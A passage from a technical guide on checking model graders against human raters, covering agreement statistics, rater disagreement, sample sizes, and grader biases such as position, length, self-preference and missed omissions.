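In SummEval, a panel of experts and a panel of crowdworkers scored the same 1,600 summaries on the same four qualities, so Narayanan could test one model grader against both. Scores from the grader, Qwen2.5 32B, had a correlation of 0.43–0.61 with the experts' average scores, depending on the quality, and of 0.03–0.07 with the crowdworkers'. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Whether the grader looks fairly good or useless therefore depends on which panel's scores it is tested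 against.

The crowdworkers were consistent with one another, which suggests they were not careless. Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts' average predicted the crowd's scores no better than the model did. A more capable grader would not have closed the gap with the crowd either. Across six models of increasing size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded about 0.05.

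The crowdworkers' scores depended partly on which article a summary came from, but hardly at all on which system had written it. Their labels would therefore be of little use for comparing systems, however consistent they were. Narayanan does not conclude that the experts were right. The panels also worked under different procedures, and the result comes from one dataset and one family of models. Even so, the result shows that the claim "this grader agrees with humans" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans. It should also say how the evaluator chose and instructed them and whether they saw each other's scores.

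Naming the raters' profession may not be precise enough either. In the German law study, three blind reviewers graded each solution with the same rubric, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 23.9 points out of 100. The pass mark was 50, so many middling solutions could pass with one reviewer and fail with another. On the 18-point scale that German law schools use, the average gap was 5.2 points.

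Nagl and colleagues compare this 5.2-point gap among three reviewers with an earlier experiment by Hufeld, in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams and the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 6.47 points. The gap can only widen as graders are added, so 5.2 points among three people suggests more disagreement than 6.47 among 23. The average of the three reviewers' scores was much steadier than any one reviewer's scores, with an estimated reliability of 0.84 out of 1, which is a good reason to compare a grader with several reviewers instead of one.

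### Disagreement as noise or as information

Researchers dispute what to do with the disagreements that remain after training and careful instructions. Some want to resolve them and treat them mainly as error. An eval has to return a verdict, and a shop with one refund policy gains little from learning that 60% of raters would allow store credit. Some disagreement is error, because people contradict themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas's finding on missing context also supports this side, since an evaluator can supply a missing fact.

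Others argue that a single label throws away information. If two of five physicians would pass an answer but it is labeled "fail", a grader that passes it is marked wrong, just as if all five had failed it. Borgohain and Mariathas favor keeping all the labels, so that evaluators can distinguish a grader's mistakes from cases where it agreed with a minority of physicians. Nagl and colleagues likewise treat a legal grade as a range of plausible expert assessments. SummEval also supports this view, because an average over its two panels would not describe either the experts or the crowd.

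Each side is right about some disagreements, and retesting the raters can help show which. The evaluator asks the same raters to judge the same outputs again some weeks later, without showing them their earlier labels. If a rater's verdict changes at random, the disagreement was noise, and more raters or a majority vote will reduce it. If two raters repeat their opposing verdicts, they are applying different standards, and a vote only hides the difference. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement is of each kind. Borgohain and Mariathas call retesting the highest priority for future work.

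When raters do hold different standards, the right response depends on whether anyone has the authority to choose one standard. The shop had that authority over store credit, but it can't decide whether customers find an apology sincere. For that criterion, the result is the share of people who find the apology sincere, and the shop can set a passing threshold if it needs a verdict.

In either case, the evaluator should store every rater's original label next to the final one. This takes almost no effort and lets the evaluator test a grader separately on the outputs where raters agreed and on those where they did not. A grader that fails outputs every rater passed needs fixing, but one that differs from the final label only where raters disagreed may be at least as reliable as they are.

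## Measuring how well a grader agrees with people

Suppose the refund shop has reference labels for 200 replies and runs its model grader on the same 200. People passed 160 and failed 40. The grader passed 152 of the 160 replies that people passed and 16 of the 40 that people failed.

| | People: pass | People: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader: pass** | 152 | 16 | 168 |
| **Grader: fail** | 8 | 24 | 32 |
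| **Total** | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Depending on the statistic, these four counts can support a claim of 95% or one of 0.59.

| Statistic | Calculation | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (152 + 24) ÷ 200 | 88% | How often do the grader and people give the same verdict? |
| Chance agreement | 0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.20 | 70.4% | How often would they match if the grader kept its pass rate but ignored the replies? |
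| Cohen's kappa | (0.88 − 0.704) ÷ (1 − 0.704) | 0.59 | How much of the possible improvement on chance does the grader achieve? |
| Sensitivity | 152 ÷ 160 | 95% | What share of the good replies does it pass? |
| Specificity | 24 ÷ 40 | 60% | What share of the bad replies does it fail? |
| Macro F1 | (0.93 + 0.67) ÷ 2 | 0.80 | How well does it do on passes and fails if both count equally? |

The grader passes 84% of replies and people pass 80%. If the grader assigned verdicts at random with the same pass rate, it would agree with people on 70.4% of replies, with both passing 67.2% and both failing 3.2%.

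F1 for a verdict is twice the number of replies on which both sides gave it, divided by the total number of times the two sides gave it. That is 304 ÷ 328 = 0.93 for passes and 48 ÷ 72 = 0.67 for fails. Macro F1 is the average of the two.

A team that uses the eval to catch bad replies should look first at specificity, because it is the only one of these figures that directly shows that the grader passes 40% of them. Kappa and macro F1 also don't show whether the grader more often passes bad replies or fails good ones. If the grader wrongly passed 8 replies and wrongly failed 16, instead of the reverse, raw agreement would still be 88% and kappa would rise only to 0.65. But the grader's reported pass rate would fall from 84% to 76%, compared with a true rate of 80%.

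Like Zhu's grader, the one in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, was lenient. On facts where two raters agreed, 87–94% of its mistakes were accepting facts it should have rejected. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a GPT-5.1 grader was stricter than physicians on 82,500 yes/no decisions about answers to Chinese medical cases. The grader marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. By macro F1, the grader still agreed with the physicians almost as well as the two groups agreed with each other, scoring 0.759 against their average of 0.772.

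The safest practice is to publish the four counts, because readers can calculate the other measures from them. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write software to find faults in code, does this for 600 judgments. The grader and the human majority agreed on 92.7% of them, chance agreement was 50.6%, and kappa was 0.852. The same counts give a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 91%, so this grader was not noticeably lenient or strict.

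### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares exactly two graders who judged the same outputs. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. Its definition is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were pooled and paired at random. For the 200 replies, *D*ₒ is 24 ÷ 200 = 0.12. The pool holds 400 labels, 328 passes and 72 fails, and two labels drawn from it at random differ 29.6% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.12 ÷ 0.296 = 0.59. It matches kappa here because the two pass rates are close.

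Krippendorff's alpha is useful when three or more people have labeled the outputs, when each person labeled only some of them, or when the labels are scores and a three-point disagreement should count more than a one-point disagreement. Fleiss' kappa is a simpler option for several raters, but it requires every output to have the same number of labels.

A single alpha for a group of people plus a grader doesn't show how good the grader is, since three consistent people can keep alpha high even if the grader is poor. The evaluator has to compare alpha with and without the grader.

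### The same grader with a different share of passes

Kappa depends on the outputs as well as the grader. The next table keeps sensitivity at 95% and specificity at 60% and changes only the share of outputs that people pass.

| Share that people pass | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67.0% | 49.4% | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 77.5% | 50.0% | 0.55 | 0.77 |
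| 80% | 88.0% | 70.4% | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 93.3% | 88.0% | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Raw agreement rises as more replies pass, because this grader is better at recognizing good replies than bad ones, while kappa rises and then falls. If the shop improves its agent until 95% of replies pass, the grader's kappa drops from 0.59 to 0.44 although the grader has not changed. Kappas from evals with different pass rates are thus a poor basis for choosing a grader. Sensitivity and specificity are more comparable across these evals, but they can still shift, since a better agent may make mistakes that are harder to catch.

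*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the same pattern among people who labeled texts for replications of social-science studies. In four studies where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, raw agreement exceeded 85% but alpha was below 0.45. With only 100 texts, a single label could change alpha substantially. For example, if people and a grader each fail 4 of 100 outputs but only 2 of those outputs are the same, kappa is 0.48. Changing one human label from pass to fail on an output the grader also failed raises kappa to 0.65.

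The choice of statistic can decide whether a grader is accepted. The plan for *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written reports on humanitarian emergencies, required agreement of at least 0.7 but did not name the statistic. All four graders reached 0.7 on raw agreement, but only one reached it on kappa. One of the three that fell short had a kappa of 0.762 on items from professionals' reports and 0.470 on items from machine-written reports, the kind it was meant to judge. An evaluator should specify the statistic along with the threshold and test the grader on the kind of output it will grade.

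### How 85% became 0.48

Norman and colleagues make the broadest case against raw agreement. They ran 21 graders on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench (where one answer is objectively correct), and 2,981 from RewardBench (which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one). On MT-Bench, raw agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Their estimate that 85% agreement is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.48 comes from these runs.

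The formula for kappa does not produce that figure of 0.48. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, and 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench as having three balanced labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie), which would put chance agreement at one third and kappa at 0.775. For 85% raw agreement to give a kappa of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be 71%.

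Ties explain just over half of the gap between the raw figure of 0.85 and the kappa of 0.48. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65% with ties included, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023 when they counted ties. Including ties therefore accounts for roughly 20 of the 37 points, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 17.

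The other two benchmarks can serve as a check because their labels have no ties. With two balanced labels, kappa equals twice the raw agreement minus 100%, so kappa should be lower than raw agreement by 100% minus the raw agreement. The table averages the published figures over the 21 graders.

| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Gap expected from chance alone | Gap reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83.1% | 16.9 points | 38.6 points |
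| JudgeBench | 79.1% | 20.9 points | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 91.2% | 8.8 points | 10.2 points |

Chance accounts for nearly all of the gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench but less than half of it on MT-Bench. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, as the table of pass rates above shows. Norman and colleagues say the opposite when they attribute the large gap on MT-Bench to its balanced labels.

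Their advice to report kappa beside raw agreement still holds. But a kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench is weaker evidence against the graders than it looks, because experts agree with one another only about as well. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that in a sample of 120 MT-Bench comparisons, the experts' agreement was 66%, for a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49.

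The changes in rank between benchmarks are a firmer result. Ordered by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Neighbors on MT-Bench differed by an average of only 0.7 points, so some of this movement means little. Llama 3.3 70B's fall is far too large to be noise, since it was 5 points behind the best grader on MT-Bench and 59 points behind on JudgeBench. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, while JudgeBench records which answer is correct, and a grader can be good at predicting people's preferences without being able to work out the correct answer. A shop can't use either ranking to choose a grader for refund replies.

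### Human agreement as the yardstick

Whether a kappa of 0.52 is good depends on how well people agree with each other on the same task, measured the same way. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 AI-generated images. The grader's kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, but its kappa with their majority label was 0.73, higher than the kappa between any two people. As with the commit messages, the pooled label is easier to agree with than one person's, and Narayanan calculates for SummEval that it becomes even more stable as raters are added. The 0.73 should therefore be compared with the kappa between one person and the majority of the others.

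Several recent studies report both human–human and grader–human agreement:

- Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, had graders decide whether models refused requests to help with research misconduct.
- *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) includes rubric checks on whether a proposed law is valid.
- Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, compared answers to factual questions with reference answers.
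- *MSI-Bench* (2026) applied pass/fail criteria to voice assistants in conversations with several speakers.
- Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *PanCanBench*, graded answers to patients' questions about pancreatic cancer against 424 criteria.
- *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) asked which of two replies put more emphasis on a given value.

| Study | Kappa between people | Kappa of grader with people | Human labels used for the grader |
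|---|---|---|---|
| Meguimtsop and colleagues | 0.878 | 0.857 and 0.868 (two graders) | Consensus of three raters |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | 0.82–0.91 | 0.82 | Combined labels of five experts |
| Han and colleagues | 0.801 | 0.813 (highest of the top-tier graders) | Each of three raters, averaged |
| *MSI-Bench* | 0.56 | 0.63 | Crowdworkers' labels |
| Alnasser and colleagues, four-way label | 0.54 | 0.52 | One expert |
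| Zhao and colleagues | 0.518 | 0.528 | Each of two oncology fellows, averaged |
| *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* | 0.41 | 0.51 | Majority of up to four raters |

Agreement between people ranges from 0.41 to about 0.9 across these tasks, but the grader's agreement with people is always within 0.1 of the agreement between people in the same row. Agreement therefore depends more on the task than on whether a person or a good grader gives the verdict. A fixed cutoff of 0.6 would reject the pancreatic cancer grader, although it agrees with each oncology fellow about as well as the fellows agree with each other.

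These figures probably overstate how well graders in general agree with people. Researchers publish them to support graders they have decided to use, and three of the seven rows compare the grader with a pooled label but compare people with one another. The last row also leaves out one of the five original raters.

A grader's agreement with people is weak evidence of its quality when the people barely agree with each other. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had a professional annotation team and a non-expert label 90 items about whether later astronomy papers had answered a question, and their kappa was 0.17. The model grader agreed with the professionals slightly better than the non-expert did, so by this measure it performed at human level, but on labels that people could not reliably reproduce. The models agreed with one another at about 0.6, so an evaluator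 who compared only models would have thought the grading was reasonably reliable.

The stored individual labels let evaluators test a grader separately on outputs that divided the raters, but this can overstate how well the grader does compared with people. He and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo seemed to judge the content of contested code summaries better than people did. But those summaries were selected because their human ratings diverged, which lowers measured human agreement, while the grader's scores played no part in the selection. When the researchers put a person in the grader's place and used only the remaining raters to pick out the contested summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage.

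### The alternative annotator test

None of these statistics gives a yes or no to the question of whether a grader can stand in for a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed their test to provide one. It needs at least three raters and works as follows for pass/fail verdicts:

1. The raters and the grader judge the same sample of outputs.
2. The evaluator sets one rater aside. For each output, the evaluator calculates the share of the remaining raters who match the grader, and the share who match the excluded rater.
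3. The grader gets a point for each output on which its share is at least as high as the excluded rater's. The excluded rater gets a point in the same way, so equal shares give both a point. Dividing by the number of outputs gives two rates, ρ(grader) and ρ(rater).
4. A paired t-test checks whether ρ(grader) is greater than ρ(rater) − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the grader, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
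5. The evaluator repeats steps 2 to 4 for every rater and adjusts the results for having run several tests.
6. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose the shop sets Rater A aside and compares 100 replies. On 84 of them, the grader and Rater A give the same verdict or the other two raters are split, so both get a point. On the other 16, the other two raters agree with Rater A 10 times and with the grader 6 times. The rates are 0.94 for Rater A and 0.90 for the grader. With ε = 0.2, the grader beats Rater A despite its lower rate (*t* = −4.0). With ε = 0.1 it does not (*t* = −1.5), although it would if the same proportions held over 200 replies (*t* = −2.1).

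A pass therefore means that the grader is not worse than a typical rater by more than the allowance. It justifies using the grader in place of one more rater of the same kind, for the same rubric and the same sort of reply. It does not show that the grader is as good as the raters, that the raters are right, or that the shop can stop checking with people. Calderon and colleagues warn that weak raters make the test easy to pass, and ask researchers to publish the agreement between the raters alongside the result.

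The test also works poorly when failures are rare. Suppose three raters all fail the same 5 of 100 replies, and a grader gives every reply a pass. Each rater beats the grader on only 5 replies, so the difference in rates is 0.05, and the grader passes the test even with ε = 0.1 (*t* = −2.3). Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which is needed when an eval has few failures.

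Real graders have this problem too. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used models to find faulty items in BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be more acceptable than the other. The models agreed with the human majority on 93.7–95.3% of pairs, at least as often as a panel of five people did (93.4%). But only 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, so a grader that never reported a fault would have agreed with the majority on 94.5%. The models found 9–20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%.

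### A version for incomplete labels

Many evals can't meet the requirement that the same people label every output. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces this requirement with resampling. It draws a random sample of outputs and a few human labels for each, then calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels. Next, it replaces one label per output with the grader's and recalculates alpha. After many repetitions, the grader passes if using its labels lowered alpha by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the samples.

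By default, the margin at the standard panel size is a tenth of the human disagreement. For example, if people reach an alpha of 0.60, the disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04. When people agree perfectly, the margin is zero, so the grader that passes everything would fail.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, including 11 that the earlier tests could not have handled. With a standard prompt, graders passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). With the best of five prompting methods for each grader, they passed in 95 (47%), though picking the best method gives a grader several chances to pass. Many of the graders that passed raised alpha. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, which the astronomy labels would not meet. A grader can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of the raters, because the test compares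 it with a typical member of the whole pool.

### The *Judge's Verdict* comparison

Han and colleagues ask instead whether a grader's agreement with people falls within the range of people's agreement with one another. Three trained experts gave 1,994 answers 0, 0.5 or 1 according to how well they matched a reference answer, and 54 models did the same task. The first step keeps only the graders whose scores have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. Correlation is not enough by itself, because a grader that marks every answer 0.3 points too low can still correlate almost perfectly. The second step therefore takes the grader's average kappa with the three experts and calculates

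*z* = (grader's kappa − average human–human kappa) ÷ standard deviation of the human–human kappas

Han and colleagues call a grader "human-like" if *z* is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. Of the 54 graders, 36 passed the first step and 27 passed both, 23 of them human-like and 4 super-consistent.

These categories are less reliable than they look from the counts. The standard deviation is calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair of the three raters. The human average used to compute *z* also seems to have been lower than the published 0.801, because a grader with a kappa of 0.780 received a *z* of −0.04, which implies an average of about 0.78. And a "super-consistent" grader agrees with the experts slightly more often than they agree with each other. Han and colleagues leave open whether this is because it is more careful or because it ignores distinctions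 on which experts reasonably differ.

When a reference answer is available, a grader that passes both steps agrees with trained experts about as well as they agree with one another. The steps don't measure agreement on tasks without a reference, such as deciding whether an apology is sincere, where human agreement would probably be much lower than 0.80. They also don't test whether the grader makes its mistakes on the same answers as people do.

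### How many labels

The published minimums for human labels are small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which accompanies the evalstats software package, recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition being compared, and the package does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15. Calderon and colleagues also treat 30 outputs as the minimum for their t-test. In their experiments, the best grader usually began to pass with fewer than 100 outputs when ε was 0.2, and needed 100 to 150 when ε was 0.1. Omar and colleagues find that about 100 outputs are often enough.

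Those numbers apply to tests with a yes-or-no result. Measuring a grader's error rates takes more labels, mainly because failing outputs are scarce. In the 200-reply table, the sensitivity estimate comes from 160 good replies and has a 95% interval of about 90% to 97%. The specificity estimate comes from only 40 bad replies and has an interval of about 45% to 74%, so the shop can't tell whether its grader catches most bad replies or fewer than half. Kappa is also imprecise, at roughly 0.59 ± 0.15, and with 100 replies the margin would be about ± 0.22.

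To estimate a specificity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, the shop needs around 92 bad replies. To find that many, it must label about 460 randomly chosen replies if 20% are bad, or more than 1,800 if only 5% are.

The shop can reduce that number by labeling a larger share of the replies that the grader failed, since more of those will be bad. It then needs to weight the results to restore the original proportions. In the image study above, the researchers drew seven images for each combination of AI system and grader score, and without weights their estimate of the grader's bias for one system would have been off by more than 0.38 points. The shop must also keep labeling some of the replies that the grader passed, because those include all of the grader's wrong passes.

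The evalstats guide adds that evaluators should tune a grader's prompt on different outputs from the ones used to test it, and should not use a grader with a kappa below 0.41. The first rule is sound for any grader. The second is affected by the pass rate because kappa is, so the shop's grader would meet the cutoff if 80% of replies passed but miss it if 20% did.

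## Errors that model graders make consistently

A grader's specificity doesn't show which bad replies it passes. Testing more replies makes a comparison between two agents more precise if the grader's mistakes are random. But if the grader always misses the same kind of failure, or always favors one agent's style, more replies only make a wrong result look more certain. Having the grader judge the same replies again doesn't help either, because it makes the same mistakes.

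### Position

A grader that chooses the better of two answers may favor the one shown first or the one shown second. To detect this, the evaluator has the grader judge every pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. The reversal rate is the share of pairs in which the grader picks a different answer after the swap. Position bias is the distance between 0.5 and the share of all verdicts that go to the answer shown first.

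A low position bias doesn't prove that order has no effect on a grader's verdicts. Suppose a grader judges 100 pairs of answers in both orders. It picks the same answer both times in 80 pairs and whichever answer comes first in the other 20. The answer shown first then wins 120 of the 200 verdicts, so the bias is 0.10 (0.60 minus 0.50) and the reversal rate is 20%. If the grader had picked the answer shown first in 10 of those 20 pairs and the answer shown second in the other 10, the reversal rate would still be 20%, but the bias would be zero.

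In the audit by Norman and colleagues, position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Small, cheap models tended to have the most bias, but a model's maker and age did not predict it well. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125, about 70 times that of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a bias of 0.083. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so graders that reason first may behave differently.

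High repeatability can hide position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash, like Qwen 3 8B, agreed with itself almost perfectly across repeated runs, scoring 0.988 out of 1. Norman and colleagues therefore advise anyone who measures repeatability above 0.95 to check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the grader reliable.

The cause of the bias is not settled, but order may mainly decide the cases in which the grader can't tell which answer is better. The audit's results would fit that explanation. Across 16 graders, the median reversal rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. The rate for Llama 3.3 70B, which was poor at identifying the correct answers, rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were the best at identifying them, reversed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

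The remedy for position bias is to judge each pair of replies in both orders and count a preference only if both verdicts agree, as Zheng and colleagues did in 2023. This doubles the number of calls and turns every reversal into a tie. A pass/fail grader judges one reply at a time, so it avoids this error.

### Length

Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Norman and colleagues measured it as the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the grader's choice. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 graders. They contrast this with literature from 2023 that attributed 20–40% of the variation in verdicts to such effects. A correlation of 0.011 corresponds to only about 0.01% of the variation, far below that range.

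It may be too large to take at face value. The audit used one prompt for comparing pairs, and Norman and colleagues warn that other rubrics could give other results. The correlation also doesn't control for quality. Chen and colleagues found that surface features alone predict many of the human votes on MT-Bench. If length is one of those features, even an unbiased grader that agrees with people on more than 80% of the clear cases should show some correlation with length. A correlation near zero is therefore puzzling and doesn't establish that graders ignore padding.

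A more direct test is to lengthen a reply without adding facts and see whether the verdict changes. Specific criteria also reduce the effect of length. Three extra paragraphs of pleasantries can't help a refund reply meet the criterion "a refusal gives the 30-day limit as the reason", but they might help it meet "the reply is thorough".

### A model's preference for its own answers

A model that picks its own answers over a rival's 70% of the time may be biased, or its answers may be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Twenty models answered the same 100 questions, and two others, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. Each of the 20 then compared its own answers with rival answers scored within 0.25 points of them. It saw each pair in both orders, and its choice counted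 only if it picked the same answer both times.

Each model also compared pairs of other models' answers of similar quality. One answer in each pair was designated the target, and the baseline is the rate at which the model chose it in both orders. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates.

| Grader | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
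| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference. A result near zero can reflect inconsistency rather than fairness. Llama 3.2 3B almost never chose the same answer when the two answers swapped places, so it had no stable preferences. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested whether each model could recognize a clearly better answer. Of the 13 that did so at least 80% of the time, six favored their own answers by more than 8 points, four favored other models' answers by more than 8 points, and three were close to neutral.

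The method treats two answers as equal in quality if two other model graders rate them as equal, but those graders' scores had a correlation of only 0.66. Three experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels on 79.8% of pairs in a deliberately difficult sample. Some models that preferred their own answers may therefore have been right.

The other weakness is that subtracting the baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, does not seem to remove general stylistic preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although they say it does. In the baseline pairs, either answer can be the target, so a preference for length helps the target about as often as it hurts it. But a model that prefers long answers and also writes them will favor its own every time. The results therefore don't show that models recognize their own work, though for a team comparing agents, the unfair advantage is the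 same whether they do or not.

A cleaner test would use cases where the model's own output is known to be worse, which could come from tasks with a human standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks at Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. An earlier report on the project, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), includes a suitable pair from a graphic design task: a cluttered graphic by Claude Fable 5.1 and a clean, simple chart by Epoch's designer. If Fable 5.1 chose its own graphic while comparable models chose the designer's, favoritism would be the most likely explanation.

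Evidence of favoritism toward related models is weaker. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found that graders only slightly favored stories from their own model family. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 graded legal analyses by its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Its thoroughness scores averaged 0.01 points below those of human raters on a five-point scale, so they showed no leniency.

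Detecting a grader's favoritism toward its own model in a pass/fail eval requires human labels. Suppose people pass 90 of 100 replies from an agent built on the grader's model and 70 of 100 from a rival. The grader should then pass more of the first agent's replies. It shows favoritism if it passes a larger share of that agent's 10 bad replies than of the rival's 30, or if it wrongly fails a smaller share of that agent's good replies than of the rival's. Ten bad replies are too few to tell, so the evaluator would have to label more.

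Using a grader unrelated to any of the agents is a sensible precaution. Yang and colleagues tested a different remedy on four models that favored themselves. The grader picked the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these criteria was chosen. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, but the reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and averaged less than 20% for the other three. Asking the grader to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

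### What is missing from an output

Fox and colleagues tested graders on 500 pairs of clinical notes, each consisting of a sound note and a copy with one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 copies and an added or altered fact in the other 202. The sound notes had been checked against a list of facts drawn from the consultation transcript.

Eight grader designs scored a copy of a note with an added or altered fact below the original in 79–94% of pairs. When the copy was missing a fact instead, they scored it lower in 50–63% of pairs, where chance is 50%. When a grader had only one note to judge, as it would in practice, no design reliably flagged incomplete notes more often than complete ones. This is a serious gap because omissions made up 54–86% of all errors in three published audits of AI-written notes.

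Checking for presence is easier because a single passage can settle the question. A grader checking for the patient's penicillin allergy knows what to look for and can stop once it finds the allergy. A grader asked whether anything is missing has to work out everything the note should contain, then search the whole note for each item. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models were far worse at finding deletions than insertions, even when given the original document. AbsenceBench suggests that attention, the mechanism by which these models relate parts of a text to one another, has nothing to attend to where text has been removed. Physicians may not share this weakness, since in another study they caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

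Rewording the prompt, taking votes and optimizing the prompt automatically changed how readily graders flagged notes as incomplete, but did not make them better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. Graders improved when, instead of searching for omissions directly, they first listed the facts that the transcript establishes and then decided for each one whether the note contains it. The list accounted for about a third of the improvement, and the separate verdict on each fact accounted for the rest.

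| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls to list and check the facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One call with instructions to do both | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the incomplete notes. Both methods also failed when a fact missing from one section still appeared in another, for instance when the summary cited an examination finding that the examination section no longer recorded.

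The refund shop has an easier task than the clinic because its rubric lists what a refusal must contain, and the list is the same for every reply. Such a list doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, since Zhu's grader had one and still marked some missing points as present.

### Failures that a grader notices but the eval does not count

In the airline test on tau2-bench, a model grader passed conversations in which the agent had made forbidden changes. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a similar problem in an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People who read one batch of transcripts found nine recurring faults, of which the automated check had caught two. In a later batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the check flagged none.

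The model grader's notes show that it noticed more faults than these figures suggest. In 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug 125 times, and 114 of those notes described a fault in the shopping cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order. The rubric had only three categories (the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalization), so the grader filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The final pass/fail check ignored all three categories and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule in the code.

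The "one in five" in the title therefore describes the whole system, not the model's ability to detect faults. That ability is harder to judge because Zhang, Wang and Lei do not report how many of the 125 notes were correct. A grader that notes a possible bug in 57% of conversations may also raise many false alarms.

The grader seemed better at catching faults visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, than faults that depend on several messages. For example, one customer asked for the price of a flat white, asked two questions about caffeine and strength, then said "just confirm my order". To judge the agent's next step, the grader has to take into account what the agent offered three turns earlier.

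The rubric had no category for half of the 30 recurring faults that people found across all batches, such as losing track of the cart or mishandling an allergy. An evaluator can look for such gaps by reading the grader's explanations for outputs that passed. If the explanations mention faults that no criterion covers, the rubric needs new criteria, and a failed criterion must be able to change the final verdict. For failures spread over several turns, the grader needs the whole conversation and a criterion that links the turns, such as "the order placed matches the last order that the customer confirmed".

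### Errors that graders share

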